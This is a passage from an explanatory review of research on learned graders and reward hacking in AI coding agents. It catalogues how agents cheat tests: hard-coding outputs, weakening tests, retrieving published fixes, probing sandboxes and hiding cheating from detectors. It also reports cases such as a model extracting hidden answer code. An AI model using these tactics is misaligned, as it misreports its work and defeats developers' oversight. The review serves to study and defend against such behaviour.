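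The evaluation could also miss a benefit. If SWE-RM's score steered an agent away from wrong patches that pass the tests, the agent's patches would improve but its test results might not. The main results come from SWE-bench Verified, in which OpenAI has since found many flawed tests. Three of the other four benchmarks also pair software issues with tests.

Wang and colleagues tried a label that doesn't depend on tests. Using records of people working with the OpenHands coding agent, they measured *code survival*, the share of lines written in one stretch of work that remained in the final merged change. The grader trained only on benchmark attempts had an AUROC of 0.45 for predicting survival and 0.48 for predicting whether developers would merge a change, both slightly worse than guessing (0.5). The best grader trained with real-world records reached 0.69 for survival.

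Survival is a rough measure of correctness, since people rewrite working code for many reasons and may leave bugs in place. The benchmark-trained grader also had less than a twentieth of SWE-RM's training data, so one trained on more data might transfer better. Only about 4% of the stretches of work had a survival label, and the result depended heavily on how the researchers used the labels. A grader trained to predict the exact share of surviving lines had an AUROC of 0.51, while one trained to predict whether every line survived had an AUROC of 0.69.

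## Training a model against a grader it can fool

A generator trained on a grader's scores learns to produce whatever earns a high score, including wrong programs that the grader accepts. As these programs become more common, the grader's accuracy falls even though the grader hasn't changed. *Over-optimization* is when the grader's score keeps rising after the programs stop improving, or even while they get worse.

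### How a small blind spot grows

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Before training, 20% of a generator's programs are correct, 5% are wrong but accepted, and 75% are wrong and rejected. Training multiplies the share of every accepted program by the same factor, and we then rescale all the shares to total 100%.

| Factor | Programs accepted (measured score) | Programs correct | Wrong programs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
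|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before training) | 25% | 20% | 94% | 97% |
| 4 | 57% | 46% | 79% | 89% |
| 20 | 87% | 70% | 43% | 71% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% | 0% | 50% |

The measured score approaches 100% and true correctness approaches 80%, because 20 of every 25 accepted programs are correct throughout training. The grader's verdict on each program stays the same, but its balanced accuracy falls from 97% to 50% because the model no longer writes the wrong programs that the grader would reject.

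On a harder task, 2% of the programs might be correct and 5% wrong but accepted. The grader's balanced accuracy before training is again 97%, but true correctness now approaches only 2/7, or 29%.

The calculation assumes that the grader accepts every correct program and always gives the same program the same verdict. It also assumes that all accepted programs become more common at the same rate, that every task has the same mix of programs, and that the generator never finds a new way to fool the grader.

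Under these assumptions, training helps even on the harder task, where correctness rises from 2% to 29%. But if the assumptions are slightly off, training can make programs less often correct. Suppose we start with the first mix, but each training step multiplies the correct programs by 1.10 and the wrong programs that the grader accepts by 1.15, perhaps because the wrong ones are easier to write. After 100 steps, the grader accepts nearly everything, and fewer than 5% of the programs are correct.

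Random errors, such as those modeled in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), do less harm. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) summarizes related theory in which such errors reverse learning only if the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. Even persistent blind spots don't always matter much. In Zhang's comparison of original and enlarged test suites, the statistical upper bound on the loss from using the original suites was 0.75 percentage points.

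### A panel that never trains the model

To detect over-optimization, researchers need a second evaluation that doesn't affect training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for this. Their tasks are medical and science questions, so the study is only indirect evidence about graders of code.

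Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A training grader decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained against either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts were not used to compute the reward.

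Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the last check and measured the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training (medical, science) | New credit rejected, medical | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
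| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results with the weak grader on medical questions. For both, the rejected share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rise could have happened without the generator getting better at fooling the grader, because mistakes would make up more of the new credit as real improvements ran out. But scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, suggest that the answers did get worse with the weak grader. The generator's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, whereas with the strong grader it rose to about 0.32 and stayed there.

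The strong grader also wasn't clearly worse than the panel. On a separate set of answers labeled by medical experts, it scored 80.2 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, within the panel members' range of 79.7 to 80.9. Some of the credit that the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved. The weak grader scored 76.3 on the same set, only about four points below the strong one, but training against it eventually made the generator worse, while training against the strong grader kept improving it. Each configuration had only one training run.

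Even a grader that applies a rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content.

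### An exact score alongside a faulty one

A panel can also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, November 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose true score a program can compute.

The task is to explain the decisions of an access policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A model with 4 billion parameters states the decision and cites the features behind it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true score is high if the model cites those features and no others.

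The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against each of several deliberately degraded checkers. The exact checker also scored every output, but its scores did not affect training. The true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Checker used for training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Works from a policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
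| Uses a language model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |
| Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Ignores unnecessary features | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

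In the first of the two runs in the last row, the faulty checker gave a score of 0.940 when the true score was 0.667. The model had learned to cite far more features than necessary, which this checker couldn't penalize. With the checker that looked only at the decision, nearly every output earned full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested the checkers on a prepared set of good, incomplete and padded explanations. They measured how often each checker scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores tended to be too high or too low. These measures, together with a short trial of how often the reward saturated, predicted which kind of failure would follow. Among checkers with the same rate of ranking errors, those that scored too high did more damage.

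A fixed set can therefore be informative if it contains the kinds of output that the generator will move toward. Including them was easier here because the researchers already knew what each checker would miss, which developers of a learned grader usually don't know.

The language model judge did no measurable harm in its single run, but its job was much easier than grading code. It only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and a program did the rest.

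Training with the checker in the last row lowered the model's score, relative to exact training, by 0.218 points on average in the original experiment but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs on a second implementation. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

### Learned graders as rewards for code

The clearest evidence for code comes from *CodeScaler*, which compares several learned graders as training rewards. Its results show a mismatch between how well a grader selects outputs and how well it works as a training reward. *SWE-RM* had reported a similar problem, in which an agent's training collapsed with a grader that selected patches well but was poorly calibrated.

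The researchers trained a generator, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 24,000 contest problems with each grader's scores as the reward. They ran the generator's programs on the tests of four coding benchmarks. The table also gives each grader's success at choosing the best of eight programs and its score on RM-Bench, a fixed set of comparisons covering chat, mathematics, code and safety.

| Reward | RM-Bench | Best of eight | Generator after training |
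|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM-8B | 81.5 | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 72.2 | 40.5% | 33.2% |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 78.8 | 38.2% | 35.4% |
| CodeScaler-4B | 82.9 | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 84.1 | 44.2% | 38.6% |
| Tests | – | – | 37.0% |

The smallest CodeScaler grader was the worst at choosing among eight programs, yet it was a better training reward than both SkyworkRM and AceCodeRM. Part of its advantage came from a safeguard in the CodeScaler runs that gave zero reward to any program that didn't parse. With the same safeguard, SkyworkRM's result rose to about 32%, still below CodeScaler's 35.4%.

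Training with any of the five graders improved on the untrained model's score of 25.0%, so an imperfect grader can still be useful. The older graders did worse on a larger set of 44,000 problems, about half of them written by a language model. The generator deteriorated throughout training with AceCodeRM, while with SkyworkRM its answers became extremely long and training collapsed. The reward also fell rapidly during that collapse, so the generator wasn't simply exploiting its grader successfully. Training with CodeScaler-8B remained stable and reached 39.6%.

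Training with CodeScaler-8B as the reward beat training with tests as the reward by 1.55 percentage points here, and by 4.23 points with a 14-billion-parameter generator. However, the final scores come from tests, as they do for SWE-RM.

### A grader can game its own reward

Developers can also train the grader with reinforcement learning, but the grader can then exploit its own reward. Bottman and Oblomkov studied this with small models that judge whether a Python function is correct. When a model answers "buggy", it can give a *counterexample*, an input on which the function fails, and a program can check it. Tests can't prove that the answer "correct" is right, so a model whose reward is based on tests is rewarded for answering "correct" on every buggy program that the tests miss.

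To reproduce this problem, the researchers gave a fixed reward *b* for every "correct" verdict without checking it. A working counterexample received a reward of *r*, and a failed one received nothing. If the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, the average reward for reporting a bug is *pr*. One of the models started with *p* = 0.735. With *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, it would average 0.735 for reporting a bug, so it would get more reward by calling a buggy program correct.

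This suggests that a model should keep reporting bugs if *pr*/*b* is above 1. The researchers tested this on two code models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At a ratio of 0.95, both almost entirely stopped reporting bugs. At 2, both kept reporting them and called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about the same share as before training.

Increasing the reward for bug reports further made the graders too strict. At a ratio of 3, the graders identified 93% and 87% of buggy programs but accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs. Training on buggy programs had made them more likely to answer "buggy" in general. Each of these results comes from a single run, and the researchers know only that the threshold for code lies between 0.95 and 2.

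A model that stops reporting errors may still be able to detect them. In a related logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the model's activations before training, then applied it to ten models that had learned to give the unproven answer. The probe still separated the two kinds of problem with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. They didn't repeat this test on code.

### Spot checks with stronger tests

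Anchoring the reward to tests is the defense with the most direct evidence in code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied generators that could write programs that passed a weak check without solving the problem. A stronger check could catch these programs but was impractical to run on every one, so the researchers used it on a limited share of the programs that the weak check had accepted.

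Their results depended on the penalty for a program that failed the stronger check. GRPO, the training method, compares attempts at the same problem. In their main experiment, a program that passed the weak check earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earned 0.5. Suppose one of four attempts cheats and the other three fail:

| Treatment of the cheating attempt | Its reward | Average reward | Difference from the average |
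|---|---|---|---|
| Not caught | 3.5 | 1.25 | +2.25 |
| Caught and scored as a failure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Caught and given a penalty | −2.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 |

Scoring a caught attempt to cheat as a failure removes the encouragement to cheat but doesn't discourage cheating. The larger penalty discourages the generator from cheating exactly as strongly as the original reward encouraged it.

It also mattered which programs the researchers checked. When few attempts at a problem pass, each passing attempt scores further above the average, so training reinforces it more strongly. Li and colleagues therefore first checked programs from the problems with the fewest accepted attempts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode problems, starting from a point where 24% of its programs cheated, and limited their checks to about a third of the accepted programs.

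In all three runs that started by checking the problems with few passes, cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten steps. With the same penalty and budget rule, checking problems in random order left 36% to 52% of programs cheating late in training, and checking individual programs at random left 46% to 56%. Starting with the problems that had few passes also took about half as many checks in total.

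The weak check in this experiment wasn't a learned grader, and the stronger check easily detected the cheating. The researchers assume the stronger check is reliable and also use it to measure success. If its tests missed some wrong programs, the generator could produce more of those without raising the reported rate of cheating.

### Stronger graders, new training data and held-out checks

In the rubric study, using a stronger grader considerably reduced mistaken credit but didn't eliminate it. A stronger grader also can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important.

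Less evidence supports retraining a grader on the generator's new outputs. CodeScaler was trained on programs from successive stages of a generator's training, labeled by tests. Including programs from both weaker and stronger versions of the generator may have helped the grader remain stable. But tests supplied the reward during that earlier training, so the generator wasn't rewarded for fooling CodeScaler. The study didn't isolate the effect of adding new programs after a generator had begun to exploit the grader.

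A held-out grader can at least reveal the problem. In the rubric study, the training score from the weak grader was still at or near its maximum at the end, long after the panel's score had peaked. The panel came from three companies, which makes shared mistakes less likely, though Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule them out. For code, developers can also hold back some of the tests. Either check becomes less useful if developers repeatedly use it to choose among training runs, because they may favor a generator whose mistakes it misses. The same reasoning supports using separate graders for training and review, as OpenAI does with its Codex reviewer.

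### Stopping early

Developers can use a held-out score to decide when to stop training, but running a panel of three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no outside grader. They showed the generator the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

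Early stopping had only a modest benefit by the panel's measure. For the three sizes of generator trained with the weak grader on medical questions, the checkpoint with the highest training score had a panel score 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, while the checkpoint chosen using the new signal was at most 0.13% below. Even stopping at the best checkpoint couldn't make up for a weak grader. On HealthBench, the 7-billion-parameter generator's best score was 0.293 with the weak grader, compared with 0.319 with the strong one.

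## Using models to catch programs that cheat their tests

Test results don't show how a program came to pass. Some wrong programs pass by accident because no test covers the bug, while others pass because the agent cheated. There are three broad ways to cheat:

- The program returns the outputs that the tests expect without computing them.
- The agent weakens or deletes tests, or changes the software that runs them.
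- The agent copies the published fix from the web or from the repository's own history.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several forms of the second and third among the shortcuts available to agents in repository tasks. A copied fix is usually correct, so a grader cannot detect the copying from the tests or the finished program and has to read the agent's working record.

A learned grader that looks for cheating is often called a monitor or detector. Shetty and Jain (2025) built one for GSO, a benchmark on making software faster. After a patch passes the correctness and speed tests, GPT-5 reads it alongside the tests, an expert's patch and a short rubric. A majority vote then decides whether the patch counts as a real improvement.

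*EvilGenie* (2025), an early evaluation, gave agents programming contest problems in an environment where cheating was easy. A model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

### TRACE

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested detectors on a much wider range of behavior in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Their benchmark, TRACE, appeared in January 2026 and covers 54 kinds of reward hacking in ten categories and four broad groups.

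| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Exploiting the test suite | Weakening a test, hard-coding outputs, writing only the code that the tests run |
| Degrading the solution | Needlessly slow algorithms, duplicated code, padding with comments |
| Exploiting the context | Copying a solution found online, taking hints from file names |
| Exploiting the running environment | Storing expected results in advance, interfering with timing |

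Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the records. The researchers specified a type of reward hacking and asked the model for a realistic conversation in which a coding agent gradually resorts to it. They also asked for honest records in similar settings, including some that would take effort to recognize as honest. Claude also made up the tool outputs, so the records are not logs of real work.

After automatic checks, three software engineers independently reviewed the records for realism and cheating, and accepted about 81%. The final benchmark has 517 records, 268 with cheating and 249 without, averaging about 26 messages each.

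GPT-5.2 did best of the six models tested, scoring 45% when it read one record at a time and 63% when it compared several. These are macro F1 scores. F1 combines precision and recall, and the macro version averages the F1 for cheating records and the F1 for honest ones. The paper calls this score the Detection Rate and sometimes incorrectly describes it as the share of hacks detected.

On TRACE's overall mix of records, tossing a coin would score about 50%. A grader that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught one in eight cheating records, and 63% if it caught 35% of them. Exactly how the share caught translates into a score depends on the number of false alarms and on the mix of records, which the researchers varied.

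### Why comparing records helps

All six models did better when they could compare records. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, with its score rising 34 percentage points when it read ten records at a time instead of one. When it read them one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the cheating, even though it had written the records itself.

A grader can learn little about what ordinary work looks like from a single record. Extending a test's time limit may seem reasonable until the grader sees other agents respond to failures by fixing their code. Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the models' explanations and found that successful detections often contrasted the agent's behavior with a legitimate alternative. Most of the benefit of grouping records came from increasing the group from one record to five, and going to ten added less.

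The wording of the prompt may account for some of the gain. The published prompt asks the model to compare several records and find the outliers, which makes little sense for a single record. If the same prompt was used for single records, it may have lowered those scores.

When comparing attempts in a group, models also described the cheating better as the honest share of the group rose from 25% to 90%. This is a problem for using comparison during training, when a successful way of cheating can spread to most of the attempts in a group. However, differences between attempts might be easier to see in training, because the attempts in a group are all at the same task, while each TRACE record has its own scenario.

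### What the models missed

Once models had flagged a record, they were fairly good at describing mechanical cheating, such as altered tests and hard-coded outputs. Those descriptions scored between 0.6 and 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0 to 0.4 for padded code, leaked information and misuse of tools.

The researchers found three common reasons for missing a hack entirely:

- The user in the record had accepted the solution, and the grader deferred to the user.
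- The agent had been open about the shortcut, and the grader took this as a sign of honesty.
- The grader noticed the bad code but treated it as poor engineering instead of reward hacking.

The last of these is at least partly a disagreement about definitions. Duplicated code and excessive comments are often just bad work, and the prompt doesn't list either as an example of reward hacking. It also doesn't list looking up the answer, which is common among real agents.

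Adding more graders may not help much. The three best models agreed on 90.9% of records, so on a panel they would make many of the same mistakes.

### False alarms

The models unanimously flagged only 3.5% of TRACE's honest records, but the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common cheating is. If a detector catches 60% of cheating solutions and flags 3.5% of honest ones, 88% of its alarms are correct when 30% of passing solutions involve cheating, but only 15% are correct when 1% do.

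A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, and during training it can also penalize honest work. Among honest records, failures may be the hardest to judge, because an agent can also get a score it doesn't deserve by mistake. Kezendirane (2026) tested this in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, using a bookkeeping task rather than a programming one. An agent matched orders to delivery records and could raise its visible score by marking unfinished orders complete or removing them from the list. Kezendirane labeled each record by replaying the agent's actions, then checked whether undoing the manipulation lowered the score.

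The set included 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures.

| Detector | Cheating attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the prompt made the small model stricter or more lenient, while the more capable model was better at telling cheating from failure. Two simple rules beat both models, but only because the researcher already knew which kinds of cheating to look for.

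Kezendirane then tested a kind of cheating that neither the rules nor the prompts named, in which the agent completed extra orders to raise its percentage. Gemini usually described this accurately but flagged none of the 25 new cases, even when the prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. As with the bad code in TRACE, noticing the behavior wasn't enough for the model to recognize it as cheating. The small model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened.

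### Agents that look for the published fix

Tasks built from old GitHub issues have a published solution that an agent may be able to find. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents would look for it when it wasn't available. Gui removed later versions of the code from the repository, blocked the network and made the files read-only, so the study measures only attempts.

The 20 tasks came from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. They came from Gui's own training pipeline and not from a public benchmark. Eight models attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Gui identified cases from the commands in the agents' records, using three levels of severity:

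- Low: searching for later versions in the repository's history or online.
- High: searching git's internal storage for deleted versions.
- Critical: searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

Routine browsing of the history and remembering the fix from training didn't count. The next table covers the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. A task counts if the model ran a flagged command in any of its three attempts.

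| Model | Tasks with flagged commands, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, MiMo V2.6 Flash | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |

The two models in the last row may not have cheated on these tasks. Their only flagged commands inspected installed packages for a task about a faulty build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Listing installed libraries counts as critical on other tasks, so some of the other models' totals may also include innocent behavior. But the agents' written reasoning showed clear cheating in some cases. One DeepSeek agent guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the original repository, then searched one place after another for it before settling for its own solution.

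Attempts were more common on harder tasks. Gui thinks models learn the habit in training environments that leak the answer, but didn't compare models trained with and without such leaks. Developers have found leaks in training. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models recovered fixes from repository history and leftover copies of the code during both training and evaluation. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, reports that a model in training gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend because of an exploit.

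### What sealing the environment achieves

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of blocking network access and of telling agents to work out the solution themselves. They had already removed later versions of the code from the repositories. A panel of three models read each record and decided by majority vote whether the agent had tried to obtain the solution and whether it had succeeded. Unlike Gui, they counted reproducing the fix from memory as a shortcut.

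The table gives results on SWE-bench Multilingual as shares of all attempts. The three figures in each cell are for an open network, a blocked network, and an open network with the added instruction.

| Agent | Tried a shortcut | Solved the task with a shortcut | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61%, 59%, 14% | 36%, 15%, 3% | 81%, 71%, 73% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 85%, 83%, 10% | 64%, 19%, 3% | 88%, 75%, 75% |
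| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 90%, 91%, 14% | 72%, 26%, 6% | 90%, 77%, 77% |

Blocking the network made shortcuts less successful but hardly affected how often agents tried them. The instruction greatly reduced the attempts and lowered scores by about as much as blocking the network did. But an instruction depends on the agent's cooperation, so Ludwig and colleagues recommend using it in addition to a sealed environment, not instead of one.

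The panel's verdicts on attempts matched people's 87.8% of the time. The judges had detailed definitions of what counted as a shortcut, which may explain why they did so much better than the models tested on TRACE. But the three judges were the same models that had acted as agents, and people checked only the Qwen agent's records.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, used a model to audit 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). The auditing model, which did not see whether each attempt had passed, judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. Removing the repository history and restricting internet access lowered Claude's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%.

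An agent that copies a fix might have solved the task anyway. The 63% amounts to about 55 points of Claude's original score, but sealing the environment lowered that score by only 14 points. If all the lost successes had relied on a retrieved fix, Claude still solved about three-quarters of the tasks where it had originally retrieved one. Some of the remaining losses may have come from the overly strict tests that OpenAI found in this benchmark.

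These rates depend heavily on the setup. Gui found almost no suspicious behavior in Opus 4.8 and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem, while Cursor found that the same model looked up the fix online in 57% of its attempts. Jain notes that telling agents to keep working without stopping made cheating more common. Results for the older Opus 4.6 also conflict. Its score fell by less than one point in Cursor's sealed environment but by 6.9 points when *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed only the later history.

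Blocking one way to cheat can also leave another available. In an audit for *Avalon-M1* (2026), after developers had removed the history from a set of training tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub.

### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

Cheating can make it almost impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

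| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The estimates vary so much partly because METR has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks.

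None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, since agents could often have solved the task without cheating, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. All three also depend on detecting the cheating, because an undetected case counts as a success. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

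### Is invented cheating easier to spot?

TRACE might make detectors look better than they are, partly because its records are short. Its automatic checks also took into account whether the cheating was detectable, so the hardest cases may never have reached the engineers.

Real records can be far longer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a benchmark built from records of agents' work on machine learning research. The median record has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and only one of the commands is part of the cheating. The best detector, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 64.9% for identifying the commands that were part of the cheating. Every record contains cheating, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a detector would accuse an honest agent.

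Even HackBench is mostly synthetic, because agents rarely cheated when their instructions prohibited it, and the cases that did occur covered only a few types. The researchers inserted cheating into 128 records that had none and added 41 natural cases. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the records for natural cases before people checked them, which would leave out any cheating that the model couldn't recognize. A collection of real cases can therefore also be biased toward cases that are easy to detect.

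Cheating may also be harder to catch in TRACE than in real agents' work. TRACE's examples were meant to be subtle, while some real agents say in their reasoning that they are looking for the answer. It's therefore unclear whether TRACE's scores overstate or understate how well models would catch cheating by real agents.

Research cited by Kezendirane gives another reason to worry about detectors trained on artificial examples. Detectors trained on cheating that researchers had prompted often failed on cheating that arose during reinforcement learning, so developers would need to test a detector on their own agents' records.

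### Using a detector as a training reward

If developers penalize a model whenever a detector catches it cheating, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to cheat, as with any learned grader. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* gives this risk as a reason to study such penalties and provides three environments for doing so. In one of them, a small model can overwrite its tests.

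Penalizing cheating during training doesn't always backfire. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalties with other remedies, and the best methods performed about as well as training in an environment that couldn't be hacked, without a significant increase in cheating. However, results varied between training runs, and imperfect detection remained a problem. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which detects cheating from a model's activations, notes that a detector's scores must stay meaningful as the model changes. Its training experiments lasted at most 360 steps and used a single model with 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about longer training or more capable models.

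Even a detector that developers keep out of training is useful only if the model hasn't learned another way to evade detection. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behavior. It credited OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since avoiding such training reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less cheating, because they may have learned to hide it.

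## OpenAI's Codex reviewer, which checks code written by the same model

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. In December 2025, Trębacz and five colleagues reported on how OpenAI built the reviewer and what happened when developers used it. By then it was reviewing every pull request inside OpenAI, and as of October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

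Most of these pull requests have no test suite that gives the right answer, so the evidence on the reviewer's accuracy comes mainly from engineers' ratings of its comments and from what pull request authors do after reading them.

### Reading the repository and running the code

Most earlier automated reviewers received only the diff, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but it can leave the reviewer guessing. Suppose a developer makes this change:

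```diff
 def fetch(url, timeout):
-    return client.get(url, timeout=timeout)
+    return client.get(url, timeout=timeout / 1000)
```

The new line is right if the rest of the program passes `timeout` in milliseconds and wrong if it passes seconds. A reviewer that sees only the diff can't tell which is true, so it may miss a bug if it stays silent or raise a false alarm if it comments. With the whole repository, it is less likely to make either error, because it can look up the calls to `fetch` and run one to check whether requests now time out too early.

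According to OpenAI's product announcement, *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer compares the stated purpose of a pull request with the diff, follows the change through the codebase and its dependencies, and runs code and tests to check its conclusions.

OpenAI compared several versions on recent commits from popular open-source projects, with experienced engineers judging whether each comment was correct and important. GPT-5, given only the diff and a default prompt, made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further. (According to Trębacz, CriticGPT influenced the methods, but OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks and it wasn't suitable for deployment.)

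The engineers' ratings are uncertain. In the talk about the reviewer, Trębacz says even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. She sometimes thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after investigating for an hour that Codex was right.

### The cost of a false alarm

A reviewer that reports every suspicion will catch more bugs, but developers may stop reading it. OpenAI therefore chose to accept a modest loss of recall in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz expresses the value of a comment as

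*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *p* is the probability that the comment is right, *S* is what a true finding saves, *V* is the cost of checking the comment, and *F* is the additional cost of a false alarm. The value is positive when

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

OpenAI doesn't publish figures for how much time a review comment saves or wastes, so the ones here are invented. If a true finding saves 60 minutes, checking any finding takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment is worth making when *p*, the probability that it is correct, is above 15/70, or about 21%. Other figures can give very different thresholds.

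| Type of finding | *S* (minutes) | *V* | *F* | Lowest probability worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| Ordinary bug, hard to check | 60 | 30 | 10 | 57% |
| Ordinary bug, false alarms badly damage trust | 60 | 5 | 60 | 54% |
| Bug that would cause an outage | 600 | 5 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Typo in a comment | 2 | 5 | 10 | Never |

The last row shows why a correct comment can still be bad. Trębacz gives the example of pointing out a typo in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth anyone's time.

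The threshold applies to each comment separately. Even if a reviewer's comments are right half the time on average, some may have well under a 21% chance of being right and waste more time than they save. To apply the threshold, the reviewer needs a reasonably calibrated estimate of *p* for each comment. The formula also treats comments as independent, although the tenth false alarm of the week probably does more damage than the first.

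Developers can adjust the balance between precision and recall with written instructions, either for a single review or in a file that covers a repository or package. Asking for every possible issue gives high recall and low precision, while asking only for critical problems that are certain to be real does the reverse. Better models can improve both. GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, even when GPT-5 had repository access and special scaffolding.

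One difficulty for oversight is that false alarms take up the developer's time, while a missed bug may hurt users most. OpenAI wants the reviewer to catch harmful code whether a model writes it intentionally or by accident. Sabotage could do far more damage than an ordinary bug, so a reviewer should report possible sabotage even when the evidence is weak. A reviewer tuned to keep developers happy may leave out such reports.

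### Why OpenAI separates training graders from the reviewer

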